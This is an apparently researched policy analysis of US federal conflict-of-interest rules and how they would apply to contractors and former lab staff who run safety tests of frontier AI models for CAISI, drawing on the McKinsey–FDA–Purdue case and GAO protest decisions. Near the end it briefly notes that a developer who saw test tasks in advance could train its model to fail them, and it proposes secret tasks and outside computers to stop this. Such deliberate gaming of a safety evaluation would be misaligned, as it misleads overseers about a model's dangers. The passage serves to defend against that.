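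In October 2008 Congress told the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to write a policy and a contract clause on contractor employees' personal conflicts of interest. The final rule, *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest for Contractor Employees Performing Acquisition Functions* (Federal Register, 2011), took effect that December. Some commenters wanted to exempt organizations such as the Defense Department's research centres, but the agencies issuing the rule refused.

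The current text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest for Contractor Employees Performing Acquisition Functions*, defines a personal conflict as a financial interest, activity or relationship that "could impair" an employee's ability to act impartially and in the government's best interest. Financial interests include wages, consulting fees, research funding, patents and shares. The list is illustrative, so a stock option in a lab would count even though the text does not mention options. The interests of close family and household members also count, and negotiating for a job at a lab can create a conflict. The regulation excludes diversified mutual funds and any interest too small to affect the employee's judgement, but it gives no dollar figure for how small that is.

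The rule applies only to a "covered employee", someone who supports or advises an agency on at least one of eight purchasing activities: planning a purchase, deciding what to buy, drafting contract documents, evaluating proposals, awarding contracts, administering them, terminating them, and judging whether costs are reasonable. A self-employed subcontractor who does such work counts as an employee of the main contractor.

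### What the contractor must do

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2020) gives the full text of 52.203-16, the standard clause that sets out the contractor's duties. When a contractor assigns a covered employee to a task, it must obtain a disclosure of any interests the task might affect. The employee must update the disclosure if a change in circumstances could create a new conflict.

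The contractor can choose how to do this. In one method that the Federal Register suggests, the employee reads a list of companies that the work will affect, then either discloses a conflict or confirms that there is none. For a purchase involving Anthropic, the list should probably include Amazon and Google, because each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 share offering.

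The contractor must keep an employee who has a conflict off the affected task unless it can prevent or mitigate the conflict in consultation with the agency. It must have each covered employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and must forbid them to use non-public information from the contract for personal gain. If an employee hides a conflict, misuses that information or breaks the agreement, the contractor must report this to the contracting officer and take disciplinary action.

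In exceptional circumstances, the contractor can ask the head of the contracting activity to accept a mitigation plan or waive the requirement. That official can agree only after finding in writing that doing so is in the government's best interest, and cannot delegate the decision.

The main weakness in this procedure is that the contractor collects and keeps the disclosures. Suppose C's biologist reports her shares honestly and C wrongly decides they do not matter. C has broken the clause, but the contracting officer may never find out, because the biologist has done nothing that C would report. C also has a reason to be lenient if she would be hard to replace.

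Many contracts also lack the clause, because it applies only above the simplified acquisition threshold, currently $350,000 for most purchases, and the 2011 rule excluded contracts for commercial items. If an agency bought C's services as a commercial service, subpart 3.11 would not require C to ask about anyone's shares.

### The same scientist in two jobs

Suppose the biologist left Lab A two years ago with fully vested shares, which she owns outright. A federal health agency wants to buy a model for its researchers and hires C to help compare the offers, under a contract that contains the clause. Lab A is a bidder, and C wants the biologist to score the technical proposals.

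She is a covered employee because she would help evaluate proposals. She must disclose her shares, and C can hardly treat half a million dollars as trivial. Giving her only the rival proposals would not solve the problem, since a low score for a rival would help Lab A. She could sell her shares or work on a purchase that does not involve Lab A. Otherwise, C would need the agency's help to mitigate the conflict or obtain a waiver.

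Suppose CAISI hires C to find out whether Lab A's new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The same biologist designs the questions, judges the answers and writes the section on risk. CAISI is not buying the model, so she is not advising on any of the eight activities. Subpart 3.11 therefore does not require her to disclose her shares or require C to reassign her.

The second job could easily affect her wealth more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A $10 million sale to a health agency would be less than 0.1% of that. A report that led the government to restrict a lab's best model could cost the lab far more than $10 million.

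The gap exists because Congress was concerned about purchasing. Her report might well count as "closely associated" work under the 2011 policy letter, which would require the agency to avoid or mitigate her conflict. But subpart 3.11 covers such work only when it concerns purchases, so the agency would have to decide for itself how to handle her shares.

The virus test could fall under the rule if the government already had a contract for Lab A's model and used the test to decide whether to accept a new version. The biologist would then be advising on whether to accept a contractor's product, which is part of contract administration. C would have to screen her for conflicts, even if she asked the model the same questions.

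### What the June 2026 rewrite would change

The FAR Council's proposed rewrite of Part 3 would leave this gap open. It would keep the requirements on personal conflicts and remove material the council considers obsolete or duplicative, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The most substantive change concerns how an agency may challenge a company's claim that information in its bid is confidential. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) adds that the proposal would make it easier to see which clauses apply to commercial purchases and subcontracts. Neither law firm describes extending the personal conflict requirements to technical testing.

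Comments closed on 23 July 2026, and the proposal gave no date for a final rule. The Commerce Department's interim text, which took effect in January, keeps Part 3 with minimal deletions. In the memorandum that introduced that text, *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, Bradley also reminds people to report personal, financial or family relationships that could cause bias "when working on a government contract".

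Read literally, that reminder would cover the biologist's virus test for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. But the reminder summarizes ethical principles and does not add a duty to C's contract. A contracting officer who wants to know whether testers own shares in AI companies should write a disclosure requirement into the contract.

### If the scientist worked for the government

If CAISI employed the biologist directly, a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, would apply. It bars federal employees from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. Giving advice or making a recommendation can count as participation, and the matter need not be a purchase. A test meant to inform a decision about Lab A's model would probably qualify, but general research on how to measure biological risks probably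 would not.

| | Contractor's employee under subpart 3.11 | Federal employee under section 208 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Support or advice on purchasing | Particular matters of any kind |
| Family interests | Close family and household members | Spouse and minor children |
| Small holdings | Exempt if too small to impair impartiality, with no figure | Publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 in the companies directly involved |
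| Test for a waiver | The government's best interest | The interest is unlikely to affect the integrity of the employee's work |
| Main sanction | Discipline by the employer and remedies under the contract | Fines or imprisonment |

According to the Federal Register, the agencies that wrote subpart 3.11 chose not to copy the standards for federal employees because Congress had passed different laws for federal and contractor employees. The contractor rule is stricter in some respects, since it covers more relatives and requires contractors to tell employees to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. But its waiver test is looser. The head of the contracting activity could let the biologist keep a large holding by deciding that the government urgently needed her. If she were a federal employee, section 208 would require the official who appointed her to consider whether the holding was large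 enough to influence her.

The $15,000 exemption comes from ethics regulations, which combine the holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children. The limits are higher for general policy, such as testing standards for the whole industry. A federal employee above the limit can recuse (stay out of the matter) or sell the shares. Federal employees who have to sell can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which contractor employees cannot get. The certificate lets them postpone the capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into approved investments such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

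### Private shares, unvested options and tender offers

These rules work less well for shares in private companies, which often have no market price and are hard to sell. The $15,000 exemption does not cover such shares, so a federal employee with $2,000 of a private lab's stock would still need to recuse, sell or obtain a waiver. A contractor would have to estimate the shares' value before deciding whether the interest was trivial.

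The owner may also need the lab's permission to sell. Private companies often let staff sell shares through tender offers, in which the company or an investor buys shares at a fixed price during a short period. The company can decide who takes part, so a tester waiting for the next offer might avoid annoying the lab, even if the test result had no effect on the price. This concern has some basis, because until 2024 OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them.

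Options are difficult to value because a small change in the share price can have a large effect. Someone with the right to buy a share at $80 would gain $3 by using it when the share trades at $83, but $20 when it trades at $100. A rise of about a fifth in the share price makes the immediate gain more than six times as large. A limit based on the option's present value could therefore understate how much the owner stands to gain from a good test result.

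Unvested options are a more serious problem. They usually vest only if the holder keeps working for the lab, so a tester who has them may be on leave from the lab or consulting for it. The tester cannot sell the options yet, and giving them up may mean giving up the job. In that case, the employment relationship is itself a conflict under subpart 3.11.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

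SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A listing gives the shares a public price and, after a while, lets most owners sell without the company's help.

A public listing also makes the federal exemption available, although the limit is low for a volatile stock. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that the first trade was at $111.50. A CAISI employee who bought 180 shares at the offer price would have paid $14,940, just within the limit. At the first trade, those shares would have been worth $20,070, and the employee would have had to sell some or stay out of any test of Anthropic's models.

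Many former staff could not sell immediately. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, so someone with 5,000 shares could have sold 500 and kept shares worth more than $500,000 at the opening price. Recusal may therefore be the only practical option for many people with Anthropic shares until about May 2027.

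Listing also makes advance knowledge of a test result easier to exploit. If the biologist knew that CAISI was about to publish a bad report on a listed lab, she could sell her shares before the price fell. Subpart 3.11 forbids covered employees to use that information for personal gain, but she would not be covered while running a safety test. She could still face penalties under securities law, though probably long after the trade. C could reduce the risk by banning its testers from trading in AI companies during a test.

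### Would strict rules exclude the best testers?

Few people know enough about both biology and frontier models to run a demanding virus test, and many of them learned about the models at an AI lab. If C rejected everyone who had ever received lab shares, it might have to hire testers who would miss dangerous abilities that a former lab employee would find. Their mistakes could make a dangerous model look safe, just as bias could.

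The cost of selling makes the objection stronger. If the biologist paid almost nothing for her shares and sold them for $500,000, she could owe more than $100,000 in federal tax. She would also miss any later rise in the share price. C may not be able to offer a salary that makes up for this.

Helping testers sell their shares would deal with much of the problem. C could give new testers a few months to sell, keep them off conflicted work until they do, and pay part of the tax. Congress could also extend certificates of divestiture to contractor employees who test models for the government. That would delay some tax revenue, but the cost would probably be small because so few people do this work.

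Recusal is cheaper and works well when a tester has shares in only one lab and colleagues can replace her. In a small team, it could remove the most experienced person from the most important test. It is also harder to apply when an agency compares several labs, because a harsh report on one lab could help a competitor whose shares the tester owns.

A blind trust would not immediately remove the biologist's conflict of interest. An independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what the trust buys or sells. But the biologist would know that she had put Lab A's shares into the trust, and she would still have an interest in their value until the trustee sold them and told her so. If the shares were private or under a sales restriction, the trustee might not be able to sell them any sooner than she could.

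None of these measures removes a tester's hope of a future job at a lab. Subpart 3.11 covers seeking or negotiating for employment, but a tester who only expects to apply to a lab next year may have nothing to disclose. A ban on working for labs afterwards would address this, but it would make testing a poor career choice for the people C most wants to hire.

The case for excluding someone is clearest when that person still works for Lab A or has unvested options in it. Even then, C could draw on that person's knowledge by asking how to bring out the model's abilities and recording the advice for the agency. C could then have people without an interest in Lab A run the test and interpret the results.

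## 2008 to 2024: McKinsey, the opioid makers and the drug regulator

A consultant can have a stake in a company without owning shares in it. From 2008, the consulting firm McKinsey advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, while also advising Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Some McKinsey consultants worked for both. The FDA has said it learned about McKinsey's opioid clients from the press in early 2021.

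Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, draws on McKinsey's emails and staffing lists. The Justice Department's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, part of a December 2024 settlement, covers much less of the FDA work but is harder to dispute, because McKinsey signed it and agreed that it was true.

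### What McKinsey did for each client

The FDA paid McKinsey more than $140 million for 76 contracts between 2008 and 2022, according to the House Oversight Committee. About $40 million came from the FDA centre that approves new drugs. McKinsey gave the committee staffing records for only 37 of the contracts, worth more than $65 million. Each of the 37 had at least one consultant who also worked for Purdue, though not necessarily at the same time. Committee staff identified at least 22 consultants who had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, but the true number could be higher because the records were incomplete.

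The staff picked out four groups of contracts as especially worrying. The table gives one example from the first group and summarizes the others.

| FDA work | Value | What McKinsey did for the FDA | What its consultants did for Purdue during the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety office, 2011 | $1.8 million | Redesigned how the office operated | Worked on evidence that OxyContin was safe, and on scripts for a meeting with the FDA |
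| Sentinel, 2014 to 2018 | $3.9 million | Assessed a system that tracks the safety of drugs already on sale | Joined meetings with Purdue and helped pitch a project on OxyContin safety data |
| Clinical evidence, 2016 to 2017 | $1.2 million | Looked for gaps in the evidence behind medical decisions | Joined calls about Purdue's opioid business |
| New drugs office, 2017 to 2018 | $2.7 million | Helped modernize the review of new drugs | Advised on Purdue's restructuring and its planned drugs |

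One McKinsey partner worked on all four. In December 2017 he started on the new drugs contract two days after starting on the Purdue restructuring.

McKinsey did the clinical evidence work as a subcontractor to MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. Such centres are supposed to be free from conflicts of interest, but four of the six McKinsey consultants on the job had worked or were working for Purdue. An agency that gave AI testing to an independent centre would also have to check the centre's subcontractors for conflicts.

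### What McKinsey had to disclose

Many of the FDA contracts referred to subpart 9.5. In one, which covered ten of the 37 engagements, McKinsey warranted that it knew of no facts that would create an organizational conflict of interest. It also promised to disclose immediately, in writing, anything that might cause "a reasonably prudent person to question the Contractor's impartiality". The FDA later told senators that it was "not aware of any disclosures" about conflicts under those ten engagements.

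The FDA relied on its contractors to assess and report their own conflicts. It would have had trouble finding McKinsey's conflict itself, because the firm does not publish the names of its clients. McKinsey's internal policy was to report conflicts it could not avoid, but to try to "minimize the scope of disclosures to what is absolutely necessary".

In March 2014, while seeking the Sentinel work, McKinsey gave the FDA a more specific assurance. It wrote that consultants who served the FDA would not be assigned to a "competitively sensitive project" for a significant period afterwards, typically two years. The Justice Department lists several later events that are hard to square with this:

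- In December 2015, a consultant who had co-led the Sentinel work met Purdue's head of drug research to discuss a possible new drug that Sentinel would monitor.
- In May 2016, consultants discussed using a colleague's continuing Sentinel work to win business from Purdue.
- In January 2018, about four months after McKinsey's final Sentinel assessment, a co-leader of that work advised Purdue on cutting costs. The areas under review included regulatory compliance.

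McKinsey admits that it did not tell the FDA about any of these overlaps. It maintains that the Purdue projects were not competitively sensitive.

### McKinsey's defence

McKinsey said in its *Statement on Report by the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) that its FDA work concerned organization, business processes and technology, and that it had never advised the FDA on regulatory decisions or specific drugs. The Justice Department's statement of facts partly supports this, since it describes the FDA projects as generally about processes and not about particular companies or products.

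This is a serious argument, but advice about processes can still affect a client. If a consultant helps redesign how the FDA reviews new drugs, every company that plans to submit a drug, as Purdue did, has an interest in the result. Faster reviews might also benefit patients, so McKinsey's interest does not prove that its advice was bad, but the FDA should have known about that interest when it weighed the advice.

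McKinsey also said that its proposals to the FDA had frequently mentioned its experience in the pharmaceutical industry. The committee's staff found these references too vague to reveal a conflict. A 2019 proposal, for example, cited a partner's work on opioids that are harder to abuse, but did not name Purdue or say that he had served Purdue and the FDA at the same time. At a hearing later in April 2022, McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels, told lawmakers that the firm had new policies to prevent this from happening again, according to Consulting.us's *McKinsey grilled by house committee over parallel work in opioid case*.

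### Did the conflict change any regulation?

Neither investigation identified an FDA decision that would have been different without McKinsey's conflicts of interest. The House Oversight Committee staff wrote only that the conflicts "may have contributed" to the opioid epidemic.

The staff did find that consultants with opioid clients influenced what officials read. In January 2018, McKinsey prepared a memo for Alex Azar, the incoming health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. A senior partner who led much of the Purdue work suggested changes to the section on opioids. He wanted it to mention the drugs' benefits and proposed that the government pay only for versions designed to deter abuse, which would have helped Purdue compete against cheaper generic drugs. A colleague objected to much of this. The later draft included some of his suggestions and no longer had a paragraph on the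 damage done by opioids. McKinsey sent the memo to Azar, but the staff did not show that he acted on it.

The memo was also not work under an FDA contract, so subpart 9.5 would not have applied even if all of it had come from Purdue's advisers. For the same reason, it would not cover an AI lab's consultant who sent officials free advice about testing.

In a February 2018 speech, the FDA commissioner suggested that Sentinel might help show how well opioids work over the long term. Two days later, a McKinsey partner complained in an email that the idea had come from a colleague who "made it up entirely". The email suggests that McKinsey could influence what the commissioner said in public, but not that anyone did so to help Purdue.

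The staff's account is weaker on generic competition because its dates conflict. The staff suggest that a variation of a McKinsey strategy led the FDA to block generic copies of the original OxyContin, but they date the strategy from 2014, and the FDA announced its decision in April 2013.

The evidence that information moved inside McKinsey is better. In January 2018, a senior FDA official sent a McKinsey partner a document that apparently concerned spending on the opioid crisis, and asked him to share it with no more than three named colleagues. The partner forwarded it to a group of consultants, one of whom sent it to a colleague who did work for Purdue. In 2016, consultants put details of the Sentinel work into a draft presentation for Purdue, then removed them from later versions. The staff could not establish whether Purdue saw either document.

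### Why no competitor complained

McKinsey could collect fees from both Purdue and the FDA without taking business from anyone. Purdue was not bidding for anything from the FDA, and McKinsey did not need the FDA work to win a later government contract. In the QualMed dispute, by contrast, Lewin-VHI's conflict had helped one bidder beat another.

If McKinsey gave the FDA weaker advice to keep Purdue happy, the agency paid for bad advice and the public bore the risk of less effective drug regulation. Only a rival consulting firm could have protested, and it would have had to discover a secret client within days. Some rivals probably advised drug companies too, and might not have wanted the FDA to start asking consultants about their clients.

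McKinsey also used its government work to attract private clients. In January 2014, two partners told Purdue's new chief executive that the firm offered an "unequaled capability based on who we know and what we know", and named the FDA as a client. McKinsey was then pitching an $800,000 project to prepare Purdue for an FDA advisory committee meeting, and began it a week later. A company that wants to know how its regulator thinks may pay more for a consultant who also works for the regulator, which gives the consultant a financial reason to keep both clients.

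### What the 2024 settlement punished

McKinsey agreed in December 2024 to pay $650 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, the Justice Department announced. The criminal charges concerned the marketing of OxyContin and a senior partner's deletion of documents, not the FDA contracts.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* covers the civil part, worth $323 million, and resolves two claims under the False Claims Act. The first was that McKinsey's marketing advice caused federal health programmes to pay for improper OxyContin prescriptions. The second was that McKinsey misled the FDA by promising to keep its consultants off sensitive projects and then assigning them to Purdue. McKinsey admitted the underlying facts but not liability.

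The agreement gives one sum for both claims, but the FDA claim was probably a small part of it. The FDA paid about $5.1 million on McKinsey's three invoices for the Sentinel assessment. The House staff's lower figure for Sentinel comes from McKinsey's list of its work. Apart from penalties, the government can usually recover at most three times what it paid, which here is about $15 million, or less than 5 percent of the civil settlement. The case is therefore weak evidence that hiding a conflict from an agency is expensive.

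The claim also depended on the assurance McKinsey gave in 2014. If the firm had told the FDA about its work for Purdue and made no promise about staffing, the same conflict would have existed, but the government would have had little basis for alleging fraud.

### What Congress ordered in 2022

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill on organizational conflicts in March 2022, a month before the House staff published their report. The House passed the bill on 14 December and President Biden signed it on 27 December, according to Chvotkin's *New Law Requires FAR Changes on Organizational Conflicts of Interest*. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* (2022), gave the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation 18 months, until June 2024, to revise the rules.

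The Act does not ban any contract. It requires the council to:

- define the three kinds of conflict;
- give examples of how a contractor's relationships with public, private, domestic and foreign organizations can create one;
- write standard contract terms, which agencies can adapt, that require contractors to disclose potential conflicts and limit their future work;
- let contracting officers take into account any professional standards or internal procedures that a company follows to prevent conflicts.

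Agencies must then update their own procedures.

One required example closely resembles the McKinsey case. According to the Federal Register, it concerns a regulatory agency that hires a consulting firm whose employees may "simultaneously perform work" for a private client the agency regulates. It is broader than subpart 9.5's example about licence applications because it applies even if the consultant is not working on an application.

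The Act probably would not have stopped McKinsey. The firm already had to disclose conflicts under at least ten of its FDA engagements, but the FDA received no disclosures. Standard terms would put that duty in more contracts and make it harder to overlook, but an officer who reads only what a company discloses could still miss a secret client. Letting officers consider internal procedures could even help a firm like McKinsey, which had a detailed conflict policy on paper.

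The council missed the deadline. It published a proposal in January 2025 but had not issued a final rule by July 2026, when a bipartisan group of four senators wrote to ask for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

### The consultant bills of 2023 and 2024

Congress then addressed consulting firms with foreign clients in section 812 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2024, which became law in December 2023. The section requires firms that advise the Defense Department to certify that neither they nor their affiliates consult for certain foreign entities, including the Chinese and Russian governments. A firm that cannot certify this must maintain a conflict mitigation plan that the government can audit.

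The Time to Choose Act, a bill championed by Senator Josh Hawley, would have gone further by barring agencies across the government from hiring consulting firms that also worked for the Chinese government or certain other foreign entities. It did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The defence act for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, included a narrower restriction on defence contractors whose lobbyists also represent listed Chinese military companies.

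None of these measures would have prevented McKinsey from advising both the FDA and Purdue, because Purdue was an American company. For the same reason, they would not stop a consulting firm from advising both CAISI and an American AI lab. But the auditable plan in section 812 would help in such a case because it lets the government check whether the firm has kept its promises.

### A consultant to both CAISI and Lab A

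Suppose CAISI hires a consulting firm to reorganize its testing programme while the firm is helping Lab A prepare a new model for release. The firm recommends that CAISI spend no more than two weeks on each model, so that it can test more of them. This may be good advice, but it would also give CAISI less time to find faults in Lab A's model. The firm could say, as McKinsey did, that it had advised only on process and never on a particular product.

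CAISI has much less power than the FDA. A drug maker needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas labs have generally given CAISI their models voluntarily. The firm could therefore argue that the example in the 2022 Act does not apply, because CAISI does not regulate anyone. The agency could reply that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Mythos and Fable. The general definition of impaired objectivity would cover the firm either way.

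Rival labs might also object more than Purdue's competitors did. The opioid makers shared an interest in lenient safety rules, and in 2009 McKinsey advised Purdue to "band together" with the others against strict treatment by the FDA. AI labs may also prefer light testing, but they compete for the same customers. If the consulting firm steered CAISI towards tests on which Lab A's model did well, other labs would have reason to complain publicly, even if they had no right to protest the contract.

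CAISI could be strict in this case. Many more companies can advise on how to organize an office than can test a frontier model, so the agency could exclude a firm that has a lab as a client and still have others to choose from. Frontier labs are also few enough that the contracting officer could name them all and ask the firm which ones it serves. The officer should then ask who works on each account. The House staff found most of the overlap at McKinsey by comparing the firm's staffing lists for the FDA and Purdue, and an officer could make the same comparison before awarding the contract.

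## 2022 to 2026: mitigation, waivers and the unfinished rewrite of the federal rules

When a contracting officer finds a conflict like McKinsey's, Subpart 9.5 requires the officer to avoid, neutralize or mitigate it if it is significant, but provides few procedures for doing so and no standard contract terms. The 2022 Act required better guidance. On 15 January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, proposed a rule, FAR Case 2023-006, to carry out the Act. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, is the fullest official account so far of how to handle a conflict, but the government has not adopted it.

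### Two kinds of harm, and the examples closest to AI

The proposal would move the conflict rules out of Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, and into Part 3, next to the rules on personal conflicts. It would also group biased ground rules and unequal access to information together as unfair competitive advantage, and treat impaired objectivity separately. A contracting officer could accept some impaired objectivity but never an unfair competitive advantage.

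Three of the examples are directly relevant to AI. One covers a contractor evaluating its own or a competitor's products, so Lab A would have a conflict over all three models in the hypothetical test if the agency were already buying them.

In another example, a contractor helps an agency develop policies or regulatory procedures that may govern the contractor "at some future point". If the Commerce Department paid Lab A to help draft a rule on reporting dangerous abilities, Lab A would have a conflict even if the rule was years away. Subpart 9.5 has no equivalent example.

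Tester C, which earns 60 percent of its revenue from labs, resembles a contractor that supports an agency on a subject while working for others with a competing interest in it. One example in the proposal is a company that helps an agency implement a law and also helps industry comply with it. Significant financial ties to an industry could even lead the agency to reject any mitigation the contractor offers. The proposal would give an officer firmer grounds for treating C's dependence on the labs as a conflict, because today the officer has to judge C by analogy with the licensing example in subpart 9.5.

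The proposal would also make it harder for bidders to hide clients. The officer would name the clients or industries that might cause a conflict, such as all developers of frontier models. Bidders would have to disclose relevant interests that were current, planned or held in the past twelve months, and name the clients involved. They would have five days to report a new conflict. But the officer could rely on what a bidder disclosed, as the FDA had relied on McKinsey, unless he or she had information that contradicted it.

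### The four methods

The first method, avoidance, means planning the purchase so that a conflict does not arise. The agency can define the work so that it needs no subjective judgement, take advice from several contractors, or disqualify a bidder. To disqualify a bidder for impaired objectivity, the officer would have to explain in writing why milder measures would not protect the government, so an officer could not reject Lab A merely because it is a lab. GAO had already sustained a protest in *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc.* (2008) because an agency had excluded a company without evaluating its mitigation plan or considering whether the company would actually have to evaluate its own products.

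The second method is a limitation on future contracting, which the proposal would require when a contractor's advice involves subjective judgement and the hope of future work might bias it. Such a limitation would do little about Lab A's private sales, as the comparison with Ramo-Wooldridge showed.

Mitigation reduces the risk from a conflict without removing the conflict. The bidder proposes a plan, and the approved plan becomes part of the contract. The contractor must report any breach, and must propose an update within 30 days of a significant change in ownership or management that affects the plan. The agencies estimated that companies would make about 3,300 submissions on mitigation plans a year and spend half an hour on each. Half an hour seems far too little time to prepare a plan that separates a lab's testers from the rest of the lab.

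Contractors also have to submit their mitigation plans on time. In a protest by L-3 Services, GAO found that an agency had received draft plans for protecting non-public information only after the contractor had finished the work.

The fourth method, acceptance of risk, would be new. An officer could hire a company knowing that its judgement might be somewhat biased, provided that the expected benefit of hiring it outweighs the risk and the risk is manageable. A risk is manageable if mitigation has made it minimal or if the agency has enough oversight to control it. The officer would have to record the extent of the conflict, how it meets the conditions and why accepting it is in the government's best interest. This would loosen the rules, because existing case law, according to the Federal Register, requires an officer to find that mitigation is adequate.

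### Why an agency could accept bias but not an unfair competition

The distinction makes sense if the agency bears most of the harm from biased work, because it pays for advice and gets worse advice than it should. Agencies take similar risks whenever they hire a company that might deliver late, and they can weigh those risks against the benefits. An unfair competition also harms the other bidders, who lose their chance at the contract, and the officer cannot reasonably accept that loss on their behalf. Unfair competitions may also discourage companies from bidding next time.

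This reasoning is weaker for model testing, because a lenient test may mostly harm people outside the agency. The proposal would let an officer consider the effect on the agency's mission, so an officer buying tests for CAISI could consider harm to public safety. An office that tests a chatbot for its own staff might consider only its own use.

### Acceptance and waiver compared

Agencies could still grant a waiver as a last resort when the other methods are inadequate or infeasible, including in cases of unfair competitive advantage. The current waiver in section 9.503 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation is simpler.

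| | Current waiver | Proposed acceptance of risk | Proposed waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts covered | Any | Impaired objectivity only | Any, if other methods are inadequate or infeasible |
| Who decides | Agency head or a delegate, no lower than the head of the contracting activity | Contracting officer, unless the agency requires higher approval | Same as the current waiver |
| What the official must find | Applying the rule would not be in the government's interest | The benefit outweighs the risk, and the risk is manageable | Other methods would not work, and the waiver is in the government's interest |
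| Limits | The decision must concern a particular situation | The officer should normally combine it with other methods | One waiver may not cover a class of contracts |
| Where the explanation goes | Contract file | Contract file | Contract file |

For impaired objectivity, the proposal could move the hardest decisions to a less senior official. At present, if Lab A's conflict cannot be avoided or mitigated, a senior official has to approve the contract. Under the proposal, a contracting officer could accept the remaining risk unless the agency's own procedures required higher approval. The proposed waiver looks stricter than the current one because the official would have to explain why nothing else would work, but Lab A might not need a waiver.

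### A firewall between Lab A's testers and developers

Lab A would probably offer a firewall first. GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008) shows why this would not be enough. The Drug Enforcement Administration had chosen a company called SRA to run its computer operations. SRA already designed improvements to the agency's main computer system under another contract, and in the new job it would comment on those designs. Nortel Government Solutions, a losing bidder, argued that SRA might "subconsciously pull its punches".

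The agency replied that SRA would earn nothing from putting its designs into practice, that officials would make the final decisions, and that the relevant meetings would take only about 2 percent of the contractor's time. It also pointed to other sources of advice.

GAO was not persuaded, because repeated criticism of SRA's designs could hurt SRA's performance record and its chances in later competitions, giving it a stake even without extra work. The chair of the agency's evaluation panel had testified that it would be "negligent" not to get the operations contractor's view, and had estimated the share of time spent on reviews at 10 to 15 percent. Neither SRA nor the agency had explained how officials would check SRA's comments. SRA would also sit, in both of its roles, on the board that reviewed changes, which GAO thought might increase its influence.

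SRA had offered to separate the staff on the two contracts if necessary. GAO called this "virtually irrelevant", as it had in the QualMed case, because both groups would still work for a company that gained from good reviews. A firewall controls the flow of information, and SRA's reviewers did not need secret information to know that good reviews would benefit their employer.

Lab A's testers would be in the same position. A firewall, as the proposal defines it, can include separate pay systems, which might help if the testers received no bonuses or shares tied to the model. But under the proposal, an officer should not accept a firewall as the only remedy when impaired objectivity creates a significant risk.

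A firewall would be more useful for protecting the two rival developers' confidential data. Lab A could keep that data on separate systems and bar its testers from working on Lab A's own models for a year, but neither measure would make the testers' judgement of the rivals impartial.

### Giving the conflicted work to a subcontractor

Contractors have used subcontractors to handle this problem before. ITT, which sold equipment that uses radio frequencies, wanted government work that involved judging such equipment, and it planned to give the conflicted tasks to subcontractors behind a firewall. When a competitor, Alion, protested, GAO had no doubt that ITT's financial interests included sales to private customers and foreign governments as well as to the US government. GAO's treatment of private sales would support an argument that Lab A's commercial business creates a conflict.

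Lab A could similarly subcontract the tests of all three models to an independent company and keep only the administration. But under the proposal, this works only if Lab A has no influence over how the subcontractor does the job. Lab A would normally pay the subcontractor, assess its work and decide whether to hire it again. The agency could reduce this influence by fixing the payment in advance, receiving the results directly and forbidding Lab A to edit them.

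Under the proposed contract terms, a prime contractor would not have to include the mitigation clause in a subcontract for commercial services, a category that could include ordinary model testing. Lab A would still have to follow its plan, but the subcontract might not hold the subcontractor to a matching duty. It would usually be simpler to hire the subcontractor directly and pay Lab A, if at all, only for technical help.

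In the Nortel dispute, the losing bidder had Hewlett Packard on its team. The agency suggested another approach, which was to keep Hewlett Packard's products out of the designs the bidder would review. For Lab A, the equivalent would be leaving its model out of the test, which would defeat the purpose of a safety assessment. Schwabe also mentions divestiture, but for Lab A that would mean selling its model-building business.

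### Several testers and objective scoring

An agency that hired both Lab A and Tester C might notice bias. If Lab A found that its model could complete two of ten hacking tasks and Tester C found that the same model could complete five, officials would know to look into the difference. Two similar results would be less informative, because both companies might gain from a low score. If the agency used several labs, their results might also be biased, because they might judge each other's models harshly to win customers, or leniently in the expectation of the same treatment in return.

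Objective scoring would limit Lab A's discretion more directly. The agency could supply the tasks and supporting software, set the time limit and number of attempts, and have a computer score the answers. Lab A would then have little opportunity to give up early or interpret a failure generously.

But the agency may have turned to Lab A because its own staff could not design such a test. A fixed procedure might also miss dangers that a skilled tester would find by changing tactics during the test. And if Lab A saw the tasks in advance, it could train the model to fail them. The agency should therefore keep the tasks secret until the test and run it on computers that Lab A does not control.

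Objective scoring works best for narrow questions, such as whether a model refuses a known list of dangerous requests, and less well for finding out the worst a new model can do.

### Government oversight of Lab A's tests

Oversight can make up for some weaknesses of the other tools, but Nortel shows that an official's right to make the final decision is not enough. The agency needs a specific way to check the contractor's judgement before relying on it.

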